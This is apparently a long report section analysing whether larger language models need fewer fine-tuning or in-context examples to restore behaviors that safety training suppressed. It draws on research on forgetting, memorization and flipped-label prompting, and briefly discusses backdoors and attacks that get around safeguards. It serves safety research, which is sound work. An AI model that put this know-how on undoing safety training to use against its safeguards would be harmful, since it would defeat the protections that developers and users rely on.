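# Does restoring suppressed behaviors get cheaper as language models grow?

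## What is restoration cost, and how is it counted?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Current models have anywhere from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The corpus contains much that developers do not want a product to write, and the model learns to write that too. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Safety training combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, and aims to stop unwanted behavior such as complying with harmful requests.

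Safety training is a small intervention compared with pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes post-training, the training that follows pretraining, as an update with a comparatively small dataset and a limited optimization budget that often changes the weights only modestly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts safety fine-tuning as a core component of modern language models but warns that the safety it produces can be fragile. A modest amount of further training, or sometimes a well-chosen prompt, can bring the old behavior back. Restoration cost is how much training or prompting this takes. How it changes as models grow affects how much protection safety training can give a model whose weights other people can change. The answer also depends on what is counted as part of the cost.

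### Suppressed and removed behaviors

Safety training might stop a behavior by destroying the mechanism in the network that produced it, or it might leave that mechanism intact and change only whether the model uses it. A user who sees only the model's answers cannot tell which happened.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) pretrained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to count how often a given letter occurs in strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter, and in many settings the models got much worse at the original task. But after fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each weight update), switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the lost accuracy, and a simple classifier trained on the network's internal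 activations could often still read off the old count. Jain and colleagues call this change a "wrapper", a thin and localized transformation on top of a capability that the model keeps.

They also trained the fine-tuned models again on data from the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had trained enough on the new letter during pretraining recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 iterations, and the others took about 3,000. A baseline network that had learned only the other letter in pretraining needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger learning rate.

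In a second experiment, closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One protocol cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model pretrained on data without twists. Thirty iterations of reverse fine-tuning raised the share to 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. After 300 iterations, the shares were 69% and 44%. The percentages move in steps of about six points, which suggests a small sample of stories at each checkpoint, so no single gap deserves much weight. But at 30 iterations, the fine-tuned model wrote more twists than the control in all six fine-tuning variants. Because the models are small and the forbidden behavior is harmless, the result supports a mechanism but doesn't show how quickly suppressed behavior would return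 in a commercial chatbot.

A behavior is suppressed if a model no longer shows it but can regain it with far less training than a control model that never had it would need to learn it. A behavior is removed if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to the control.

Many cases fall between suppression and removal. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules survived for orders of magnitude more steps, until random drift in the weights wore them away. A model pretrained on English and French showed a similar gap when fine-tuned on English alone, and it stopped producing French well before the hundredth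 step. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data, the model recovered it at once if its representations of French were still intact, and far less readily once they had begun to decay. So the same fine-tuning run can first suppress a behavior and, if it goes on long enough, come close to removing it. Luo and colleagues narrowed the training data but did not penalize the old behavior as safety training does, so their step counts may not carry over to safety training.

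Other papers distinguish suppression from erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. Otherwise it classes the capability as erased, even if the model can relearn some of it through light fine-tuning. A behavior that returns after a handful of training examples can therefore count as erased under this rule, though it is clearly suppressed under the cost rule. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) is stricter. It reserves "unlearning" for methods whose result approximates a model retrained without the data in question, and classes anything less as suppression, editing or alignment.

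### Examples, tokens and compute

Let n(N) be the smallest number of examples needed to restore a suppressed behavior to a chosen level in a model with N parameters, while keeping the model's general ability intact. Changing any part of this definition can change the number.

"Fewest" means the minimum over every possible training recipe. No experiment tries them all, so a measured cost is an upper bound on the true one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) address this by retraining at several learning rates and keeping the result of the most effective one. If researchers search harder for good recipes at one model size than at another, that difference alone can produce a trend in measured cost.

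The chosen level of recovery has to be stated because a model might comply with half of all harmful requests after ten examples but need hundreds more to comply with nearly all. An older measure from machine unlearning research, "relearn time", is the number of passes through the data a model needs to regain its original accuracy. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), requiring exactly the original accuracy can be misleading, so a later measure, the Anamnesis Index, allows a margin around it.

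A test of whether a model's behavior has changed must also check its general ability, because a broken model can look like a changed one. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then compared ways of stopping the cheating. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, gradient ascent (training the model away from the unwanted answers) cut the rate of cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%. But accuracy on the questions with hints also fell to 0.7%, far below what guessing would score. Tests that restore suppressed behaviors need the same check.

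Researchers can describe how the number of examples needed, n(N), changes with the number of parameters, N, by using a power law in which n(N) is proportional to N^(−b). If b is 0, every model needs the same number of examples. If b is above 0, larger models need fewer, and doubling the parameters divides the number by 2^b. Restoration may not follow a power law, but the exponent b lets researchers compare experiments that used different models.

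A falling number of examples does not imply falling compute, because each example costs more to process in a larger model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. Running one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many. Training therefore uses about 6N operations per token, a factor that *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses. The compute for restoration is then

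C(N) ≈ 6 × N × n(N) × (tokens per example) × (passes through the data).

With n(N) proportional to N^(−b), C(N) is proportional to N^(1−b). Compute falls with size only if b is above 1.

Suppose that restoring some behavior in a model of 8 billion parameters takes 100 examples of 500 tokens, each seen five times. That is 250,000 tokens and about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The same data on a model of 70 billion parameters takes about 1.05 × 10¹⁷. How many examples the larger model really needs depends on b:

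| b | Examples needed at 70 billion parameters | Operations | Compared with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ | 8.75 times as many |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 times as many |
| 1 | 11 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | about a third |

At b = 0.5, restoring the larger model takes about a third as many examples but about three times as much compute. It is therefore cheaper for someone who has to write the examples by hand and more expensive for someone who rents the hardware. Both models need very little compute. Even the run of 1.05 × 10¹⁷ operations is about a thousandth of a petaflop-day, the unit Kaplan and colleagues use, which equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

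Training steps are a less steady unit than tokens. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games and varied the number of sequences in each step. In their longer runs, using a quarter as many sequences per step multiplied the tokens needed by 1.1 to 1.65 and the steps needed by 4.3 to 6.6. Token counts also depend on whether they include preparatory steps. Resuming training took 50 steps to restore the optimizer's state, and those steps contained no examples of the skill under study. Models reached the target with at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that training from scratch required if those steps are excluded, and 3.1% to 7.5% if they are included.

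It also has to be clear which examples count. Marosi and Antal took models that had learned to respond to check, used gradient ascent to make them unlearn it, and resumed training on chess with every response to check left out of the training signal. Within 12 steps the models again put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes. The restoration cost was therefore zero when counted in examples of the skill, but small when counted in tokens.

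### Costs and scores

Many experiments give every model the same amount of training and report how strongly the behavior has returned. That result is a fixed-budget score, which differs from a cost. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain the difference with a curve of a learner's error against the number of training examples. The score is the error at a fixed number of examples, while the cost is the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error.

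Scores can put two learners in the wrong order, because the order can depend on how much training they have had. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, learners must say whether the sum of certain bits in a string is odd or even. One learner receives the right answer, occasionally flipped at random, so it does fairly well from the first example and never improves. Another receives the raw bits, so it is useless at first but becomes perfect once it has seen enough independent strings to solve for the rule. A milder reversal occurred in the twist experiment of Jain and colleagues, where the model that had unlearned twists was well ahead of the control at 30 iterations but behind it, 75% to 81%, by 3,000.

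If someone fine-tunes models of several sizes on the same harmful data and the largest scores worst for safety, that is some evidence that the largest learned fastest at that budget. It does not give b, because a gap of 20 points in compliance does not translate into a number of examples. To get a cost, the experimenter has to repeat the training at several budgets and find where each model crosses the chosen level. The budgets also need to be close together. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) tested how fast a model relearns invented facts at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more updates. The crossing for facts the model had never seen fell just under 4 updates, and prior learning saved about 0.69 of an update, which is less than the spacing of the budgets. Interpolation can produce such a figure, but only roughly.

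### What "larger" means

Scale usually means the number of parameters, which is what N denotes here. Kaplan and colleagues treat scale as three factors, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the compute used for training, and find that performance improves most when all three grow together. Developers often do this, so if a 70-billion-parameter model also saw more pretraining text than its 8-billion-parameter sibling, either the extra parameters or the extra text could explain a difference in restoration cost. Scale can also mean measured capability, but a small recent model can outscore a large old one on every benchmark, so a trend in capability need not be a trend in size.

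Marosi and Antal separated the effect of model size from that of general progress. They measured a model's general progress by its prediction error on text unrelated to the skill in question, and compared models of different sizes at equal progress. Their main experiments concern skills withheld from pretraining rather than suppressed, but the method would also apply to suppressed skills. In chess, the cost of acquiring a skill, as a share of the cost from scratch, fell about tenfold for each logit (a unit of log odds) of progress beyond a threshold. At a given distance from that threshold, it fell by a further factor of about two for each tenfold increase in parameters. Comparing models by size alone would have mixed these two effects.

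### The need for a comparison model

Two models with the same outputs can need different amounts of training to learn the same thing. Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a twin on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the twin's almost perfectly in both languages, so it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the twin. A freshly initialized network trained to imitate the twin's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the twin did, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from something left in its weights.

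Restoration cost therefore has to be compared with m(N), the number of examples needed to teach the same behavior to a comparable model that never had it. Relative restoration cost is n(N) divided by m(N). A value near 1 means that the behavior was removed, and a value far below 1 means that it was only suppressed. Zhou traces the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 measured memory by how much faster people relearned what they seemed to have forgotten, a quantity he called savings.

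The reference point also matters when comparing models of different sizes. If larger models learn everything from fewer examples, they also need fewer to restore a suppressed behavior, and that trend isn't evidence about safety training in particular. Let m(N) be proportional to N^(−a). Relative restoration cost is then proportional to N^(a−b) and falls with size only if b is greater than a. Say the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs 100 examples to restore the behavior, and a comparable model that never had it needs 1,000. With a and b both at 0.5, the numbers at 70 billion parameters are 34 and 338. Restoration now takes about a third as many examples, but its relative cost is still 10%. The 34 is the relevant number for misuse, while the 10% is relevant to whether safety training reaches less deep in larger models. Measuring in compute gives the same relative cost, since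 the factor of 6N appears in both costs and cancels, provided the two models process examples of the same length for the same number of passes.

The same reasoning separates restored behaviors from installed ones. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a planted cue appears in the prompt, is usually new to the model. An experiment that plants backdoors in models of several sizes therefore measures how fast they learn, which is closer to m(N) than to n(N). Some behaviors are partly present before they are installed. He and colleagues trained models to follow hints, but even before this training, the hint moved the answer to the wrong option on 26.1% of the questions that GPT-OSS-20B otherwise got right, and on 19.8% for Qwen3-4B. Training raised both figures to about 70%. Once He and colleagues had suppressed this behavior, bringing it back was restoration, though they had mostly installed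 it themselves.

A randomly initialized network is the wrong baseline for restoration cost, because even a pretrained model that never saw the behavior can use its general knowledge to learn it. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models never trained on responses to check needed under 1% of the tokens that a network starting from nothing required, not counting the preparatory steps. Measured against random initialization, such a model would appear to have a suppressed skill that it had in fact never learned. Marosi and Antal therefore matched models on general progress and compared those that had never had the skill with those that had learned and then lost it. The models that had never had it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, which puts the relative restoration cost at 5% to 20%. For subject–verb agreement in ordinary web text, the factor was only 0.8 to 2.7, but there the removal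 methods had not reduced the skill to the level of an untrained model.

Zhou controlled for familiarity with the words involved. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented facts of the form "this entity's element is that substance". A control version of the model saw the same entities and substances but never the pairings. Further training on other material then made the learned facts harder to elicit. Relearning them cost about 18% less than teaching new facts from scratch, a relative cost of roughly 0.8. The percentage is approximate because forgetting was only partial and the comparison with new facts used a separate set of items. The experiment also tested only one model size, so it leaves both a and b unknown.

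## Do larger models learn faster from fine-tuning, and forget less?

Research on fine-tuning unrelated to safety gives estimates of the exponent a, which describes how the amount of training needed to teach a model something new falls as the model grows. Research on forgetting bears on whether b differs from a, because it measures how much of a model's earlier training survives later training. Safety training and any fine-tuning a user does afterwards both count as later training.

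### Fine-tuning data and model size

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much fine-tuning data pretraining is worth. They trained transformers of many sizes on code in the programming language Python, some from random initialization and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained model they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size, starting from nothing, would have needed to predict Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

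D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. The fit holds over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data.

The paper's example is a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed about 300 million characters of Python to match it, roughly a thousand times as much. The formula gives about 140 million, which is within a factor of about two. A model with 400 million parameters gets 2.4 times as much effective data from the same 300,000 characters, since 10^0.38 is 2.4. To match that, the smaller model would need to be fine-tuned on about 130 times as much Python, some 39 million characters, because effective data grows only as the 0.18 power of fine-tuning data.

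In this regime, models of different sizes trained from scratch on the same small dataset perform about equally well, so equal effective data means roughly equal performance. The amount of data needed to learn Python to a fixed level is then proportional to N^(−0.38/0.18), which makes a about 2.1. Because this is well above 1, larger models need less compute as well as fewer examples. The model with 400 million parameters needs about 130 times less data than one a tenth its size and uses ten times the compute per token, so each pass through the data takes about 13 times less compute, not counting pretraining.

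Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, ran a similar study on supervised tasks. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate or summarize. Their formula for a model's error on held-out text is

error = A × N^(−s) × D^(−d) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and s and d say how much the model's size and the fine-tuning data help. Holding the error fixed gives a = s/d. Applying the same division to the Python results gives the following values. The first two rows come from the Python experiments and the other three from full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, in the study of translation and summarization.

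| What the model learns | Size exponent | Data exponent | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, after pretraining on text | 0.38 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| Python, after pretraining on text and other code | 0.38 | 0.096 | 4.0 |
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Summarization | 0.24 | 0.087 | 2.8 |

Taken literally, an a of 3.5 means that doubling the parameters cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 11. But these values are high mainly because the data exponents are low. The extreme case in the results of Zhang and colleagues is English–Chinese translation with prompt tuning, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a short string of vectors added in front of the input. The exponents there are 0.33 and 0.015, so a is about 22, and doubling the model would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4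 million. That prediction is unrealistic for a real model. Under the fit, ten times as many examples remove only about 3% of the reducible error, so a smaller model cannot make up the gap with any realistic dataset.

Both formulas multiply a term for model size by a term for data, so ten times the data brings the same proportional improvement at every size. In these fits, larger models do better only because they have a head start. Hernandez and colleagues estimate this head start by extending their formula down to a single character of fine-tuning data. A model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would start with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples in the prompt would multiply that by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the fit by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and treats examples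 in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data.

The head start may not carry over to suppressed behaviors. After safety training, a large model and a small one may both show almost none of the behavior, so any advantage the large model has would have to be in internal representations that its outputs no longer show. The datasets are also far bigger than restoration needs. The smallest that Zhang and colleagues used had 8,000 examples, while the worked example in the previous section used 100.

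Two details limit how far these exponents can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues chose learning rates by searching on their 1-billion-parameter model and used them at every size, and their formula predicted the 16-billion-parameter model poorly on English–Chinese translation, partly because that model's pretraining had been unstable. To separate the effect of parameters from that of pretraining data, they used intermediate checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model as stand-ins for shorter pretraining. In full fine-tuning, the exponent for parameters was about two to two and a half times the exponent for pretraining data. Parameters therefore seem to matter in their own right, though much less in the chess experiments of Marosi and Antal, where the training needed to learn a skill, as a share of the training needed from scratch, fell with an exponent of about 0.3 at equal general progress.

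Pretraining can also hinder later learning. When Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 million parameters on more than 100 million characters of Python, the models ended up worse than same-sized models trained on Python alone, an effect they call ossification. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the same problem by training small image classifiers first on images with random labels, then for four times as long mostly on correctly labeled ones. The smallest networks never caught up with networks of the same size that had seen correct labels from the start. This gap shrank sharply as networks grew and nearly vanished in the largest ones.

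The gap persisted in language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. All three were worse at English if they had spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish instead of English, even though every model trained on the same mostly English mixture in the second half. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with the parameters, so the largest model had about as little spare capacity as the smallest. Spare capacity probably protected the larger image classifiers, and a language model does not gain it from extra parameters if its developers also give it proportionally more text.

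### Memorization

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many times each had to see its training text before its top guess for the next token was correct for a chosen share of the text. This measures the training needed to reach a set level of memorization, rather than the level reached after a fixed amount of training. On a corpus of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%, even when every model used the same learning rate.

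The effect of model size depended heavily on the memorization level chosen. Every model reached 40% within the first few passes, so the number of passes needed showed no trend with size there, which is a floor effect. Among models trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, the smaller ones reached low levels sooner, and the larger ones were faster only above 60% to 70%.

More recent work measures how much pretrained models memorize when trained on new documents. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on a set of documents and tested how many of 200 they could reproduce exactly. After six passes, models of 1 billion to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1%, while two models of 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had memorized 47% and 67%. Because the test fixes the number of passes and gives no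 credit for partial matches, the number of passes needed may improve more smoothly with size than this jump suggests. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), which scored partial matches over eight passes, the score rose steadily with size across Pythia, a family of open models.

The 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter one. *Democratizing AI* attributes this to the training settings, which were the same for every model and probably wrong for the largest. Using the same settings for every model can therefore make the largest look harder to change than it is.

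Changing the training settings with model size can also mislead. *TRAP* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and measured how much of the training data they memorized. At each of three learning rates used for all sizes, the largest model memorized the most. But when the two smaller models trained at ten times the largest model's learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less than the 70-million-parameter one. That reversal reflects the difference in learning rates rather than size, so a trend across fine-tuned models is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate used for each.

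Memorizing a text also differs from picking up a behavior, because a model that has regained a behavior shows it on requests outside the training data. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) comes closer to testing this kind of generalization. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on reasoning problems and measured their error on unseen problems. Larger models reached a lower error early in training, but with further training their error rose faster as they began to memorize the examples at the expense of the general skill. They also did best with smaller learning rates. A larger model may therefore need less data to learn something but also tolerate less overtraining, which matters for a definition of restoration cost that requires general ability to stay intact.

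### Forgetting

A neural network trained on a new task often gets worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested how forgetting depends on model size, mostly with image classifiers. They pretrained the classifiers on about 14 million labeled images, then trained them to sort small pictures into five classes, such as airplanes and cats, and then into five others, such as dogs and ships. After the second task, a model with 5.7 million parameters had lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, while a model with 86.7 million parameters had lost less than half a percent.

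They varied the learning rate and the number of steps on the second task, and recorded the best first-task accuracy at each level of second-task accuracy. This guards against the possibility that larger models forget less only because they have learned less of the new task. They also stopped first-task training early for some pretrained models, so that these models did no better on the first task than models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, so their advantage did not come only from starting with higher first-task accuracy. Without pretraining, size gave no clear benefit.

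The likely reason is that larger pretrained models represent different classes with less overlap. If two tasks use separate directions in the network's activations, training on one does less damage to the other. Pictures from different classes produced activations that overlapped less in pretrained models than in models without pretraining, and the overlap fell as the pretrained models grew. For one architecture, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.466 with pretraining and 0.907 without it. The small language-model experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues showed a similar trend, but not the clean power law they had found for images.

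Later studies of language models support this and suggest that spare capacity explains it. Tirumala and colleagues trained models once on a batch of unseen text, then returned them to their ordinary training data. The models' memory of the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed invented tasks, such as comparing tokens by a made-up ordering, into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, at controlled rates. Larger models learned rarer tasks. In a small model, updates from ordinary text undid what the model had learned from each brief exposure to a rare task before the next exposure arrived. In a model with 1 billion parameters, those updates were almost perpendicular to the direction the task needed, so the model kept most of what it had learned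 and built on it.

The work of Huang and colleagues also suggests that model size affects which behaviors there are to restore. If a harmful behavior is rare in the pretraining corpus, a small model may never learn it, while a larger model learns it and safety training then suppresses it. Fine-tuning would restore the behavior in the larger model but teach it to the smaller one for the first time. Without measuring m(N) at both sizes, the experimenter cannot distinguish this effect from a difference in how deeply safety training reaches.

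Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested capacity directly in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained models of several sizes to the same pretraining loss, then fine-tuned them from English to Spanish until all had the same Spanish loss. Larger models forgot less English. When they fixed the size at 6 million parameters and pretrained for longer, the models forgot more. A model of this size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could not. They note that developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they run cheaply, whereas the most compute-efficient recipes use 7 to 20.

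*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining when fine-tuned on another kind of text, while larger models retained more. Mixing as little as 1% of pretraining data into the fine-tuning set reduced forgetting at every model size.

Several studies of ordinary fine-tuning find no such benefit from size:

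- *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that forgetting got worse as models grew, consistently across a wide range of sizes, and contrasts this with the result of Ramasesh and colleagues.
- *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on science questions. Larger models began with better general abilities, but reaching high accuracy on the new task cost a substantial part of the old ones at every size.
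- *CapTrack* (2026) pooled models from several families into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting except for a few abilities, such as citing sources, where the small models did worse.
- *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated its experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and again saw catastrophic forgetting, which well-chosen settings could largely avoid.

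The studies disagree partly because they gave their models different amounts of training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting across the Pythia family fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 nats at 12 billion. But the larger models had seen far fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter, and when the training ran longer, they forgot too. The paper describes forgetting at scale as "deferred rather than absent". *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites a similar earlier result, in which longer training erased the advantage of larger networks.

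Learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps. Larger models often do best at lower learning rates, so using the same rate for every size will make them forget more than they have to. That could explain why some fine-tuning studies see forgetting rise with size. The effect of longer pretraining is less clear. Ramasesh and colleagues found that image models forgot less the longer they had been pretrained. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the opposite finding in language models, where prolonged pretraining increased forgetting, and looks for the cause in the optimization rather than in limited capacity. Studies that control for pretraining loss, as Marek and colleagues did, give a cleaner test of size, and their results favor larger models.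 That advantage is much less certain in an ordinary fine-tuning run, where the settings haven't been adjusted for size.

### How retention affects safety training

If larger models do forget less, the effect on restoration depends on which training they retain. A model with public weights goes through at least three stages: pretraining, safety training, and whatever fine-tuning its users apply. If the model forgets less of its pretraining during safety training, more of the pretrained behavior is suppressed rather than removed, and the relative restoration cost is low. If it forgets less of its safety training during later fine-tuning, a user who fine-tunes it for some harmless purpose is less likely to undo the safety training by accident.

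Harwani and Zheng's experiments with image classifiers suggest how the first effect could arise. They recorded which units responded most strongly after each of two phases of training. In small networks the two sets overlapped heavily, so the second phase had reused units from the first. In large networks the overlap was smaller. If safety training works the same way, a large model would learn to refuse mostly with units that its pretrained behavior does not depend on, leaving the units behind that behavior unchanged. This resembles the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found in small transformers. But Harwani and Zheng did not test whether their large networks could relearn the first phase more quickly, and they measured the overlap only in simple image networks.

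The most direct evidence on the second effect in ordinary fine-tuning is that models forget safety training, among other things. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tracked a range of abilities while models learned new tasks. Most of the loss came from tests that require the model to write an answer, two of which measure how it handles harmful requests and attempts to get around its safeguards. The main results held at 14 billion parameters, so greater size did not by itself protect the safety training.

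The two effects need not be equally strong. Pretraining exposes a model to a behavior many times over a very long run, while safety training is short. When Tirumala and colleagues repeated a batch several times before returning a 125-million-parameter model to its usual data, the model remembered more of the batch. If repetition matters in the same way for behaviors, a larger model would retain its pretraining more firmly than its safety training, which would make suppressed behaviors easier to restore. Pretraining and safety training compete directly in rebound, the fast return of a safety-trained model toward its pretraining behavior.

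Unlike accidental loss, deliberate restoration involves training the model on examples of the suppressed behavior. The result therefore depends on how fast the model learns as well as how well it retains earlier training. A larger model could keep its safety training better through harmless fine-tuning and still lose it after fewer harmful examples. This means experiments on harmless fine-tuning can't establish how much training an attack takes, and experiments on attacks can't establish how often ordinary users will weaken a model's safeguards by mistake.

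We also can't infer how many examples it takes to restore a behavior from how much of it survives safety training. Suppose the same safety training reduces an unwanted behavior to 2% of responses in a small model and 30% in a large one. The training has worked less well in the large model, but there is less to restore because much of the behavior was never suppressed. To compare the models, an experimenter would have to continue safety training until both were at 2%, then count the examples needed to bring the behavior back to a chosen level. The large model would have had more safety training by then. The extra training might have weakened the old representations, as the longer runs of Luo and colleagues did, or it might only have made the model better at not using them. In the first case, the number of examples needed would rise with model size. In the second, it could fall even though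 the large model took more training to make safe.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section does not cover "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al. 2024), which the brief asks for. The researcher's note says that paper was marked not to be used and that no usable replication turned up, so I did not describe it from memory either. Later sections that refer back to it will need adjusting, or the paper will need clearing for use. -->

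## Do larger models need fewer examples in the prompt?

A model can pick up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, without the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it gives people a second way to restore a suppressed behavior. Anyone who can write to a chatbot can use it, whereas fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that trains them. The effort is then measured by the number of examples the prompt must contain, and the user has to include them again in every new conversation.

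### In-context learning and model size

The first broad evidence that size helps came from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and tested each with no examples, one example, and as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with size when the prompt had no examples, and faster when it had many. On a toy task, removing stray symbols from a word, each added example helped the larger models more. That suggests larger models need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, although Brown and colleagues call the 42-benchmark average only a heuristic guide. Even the largest model struggled on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

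On most of these benchmarks, pretraining already favors the correct answers. To restore a suppressed behavior, the examples have to overcome something the model has learned. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether examples can do this by flipping the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%, and one that ignored them would do as well as usual. With 16 examples per class, small models barely changed their answers, while the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. No GPT-3 model's accuracy fell clearly below chance, even at 175 billion parameters.

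Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so only the examples showed what each word stood for. Larger models lost less accuracy from this change and gained more from each added example. On one dataset, Google's PaLM did no better than chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but much better with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model to follow written instructions, made PaLM better at learning the meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. When the labels were flipped, plain PaLM models' accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31%, while no instruction-tuned version fell below chance. The tuning canceled the effect of size in the PaLM family, but not in every family, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models.

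In later tests, smaller open models also struggled to follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sentiment datasets fell from over 90% to 47% and 48%, so it neither kept its old answers nor adopted the new rule. (The paper's headline measure is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that are both correct and in line with the flipped labels.) *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave Llama and Falcon models as many examples as they could take, and most still did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones.

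Flipped labels contradict what a model learned in pretraining, while examples of a suppressed behavior agree with it and contradict only the later safety training. Safety training is a much smaller intervention than pretraining, so a few examples may restore a suppressed behavior even in a model too small to follow flipped labels. The size at which models begin to follow flipped labels is therefore a poor guide to the size at which restoration becomes possible.

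### Results on recent models

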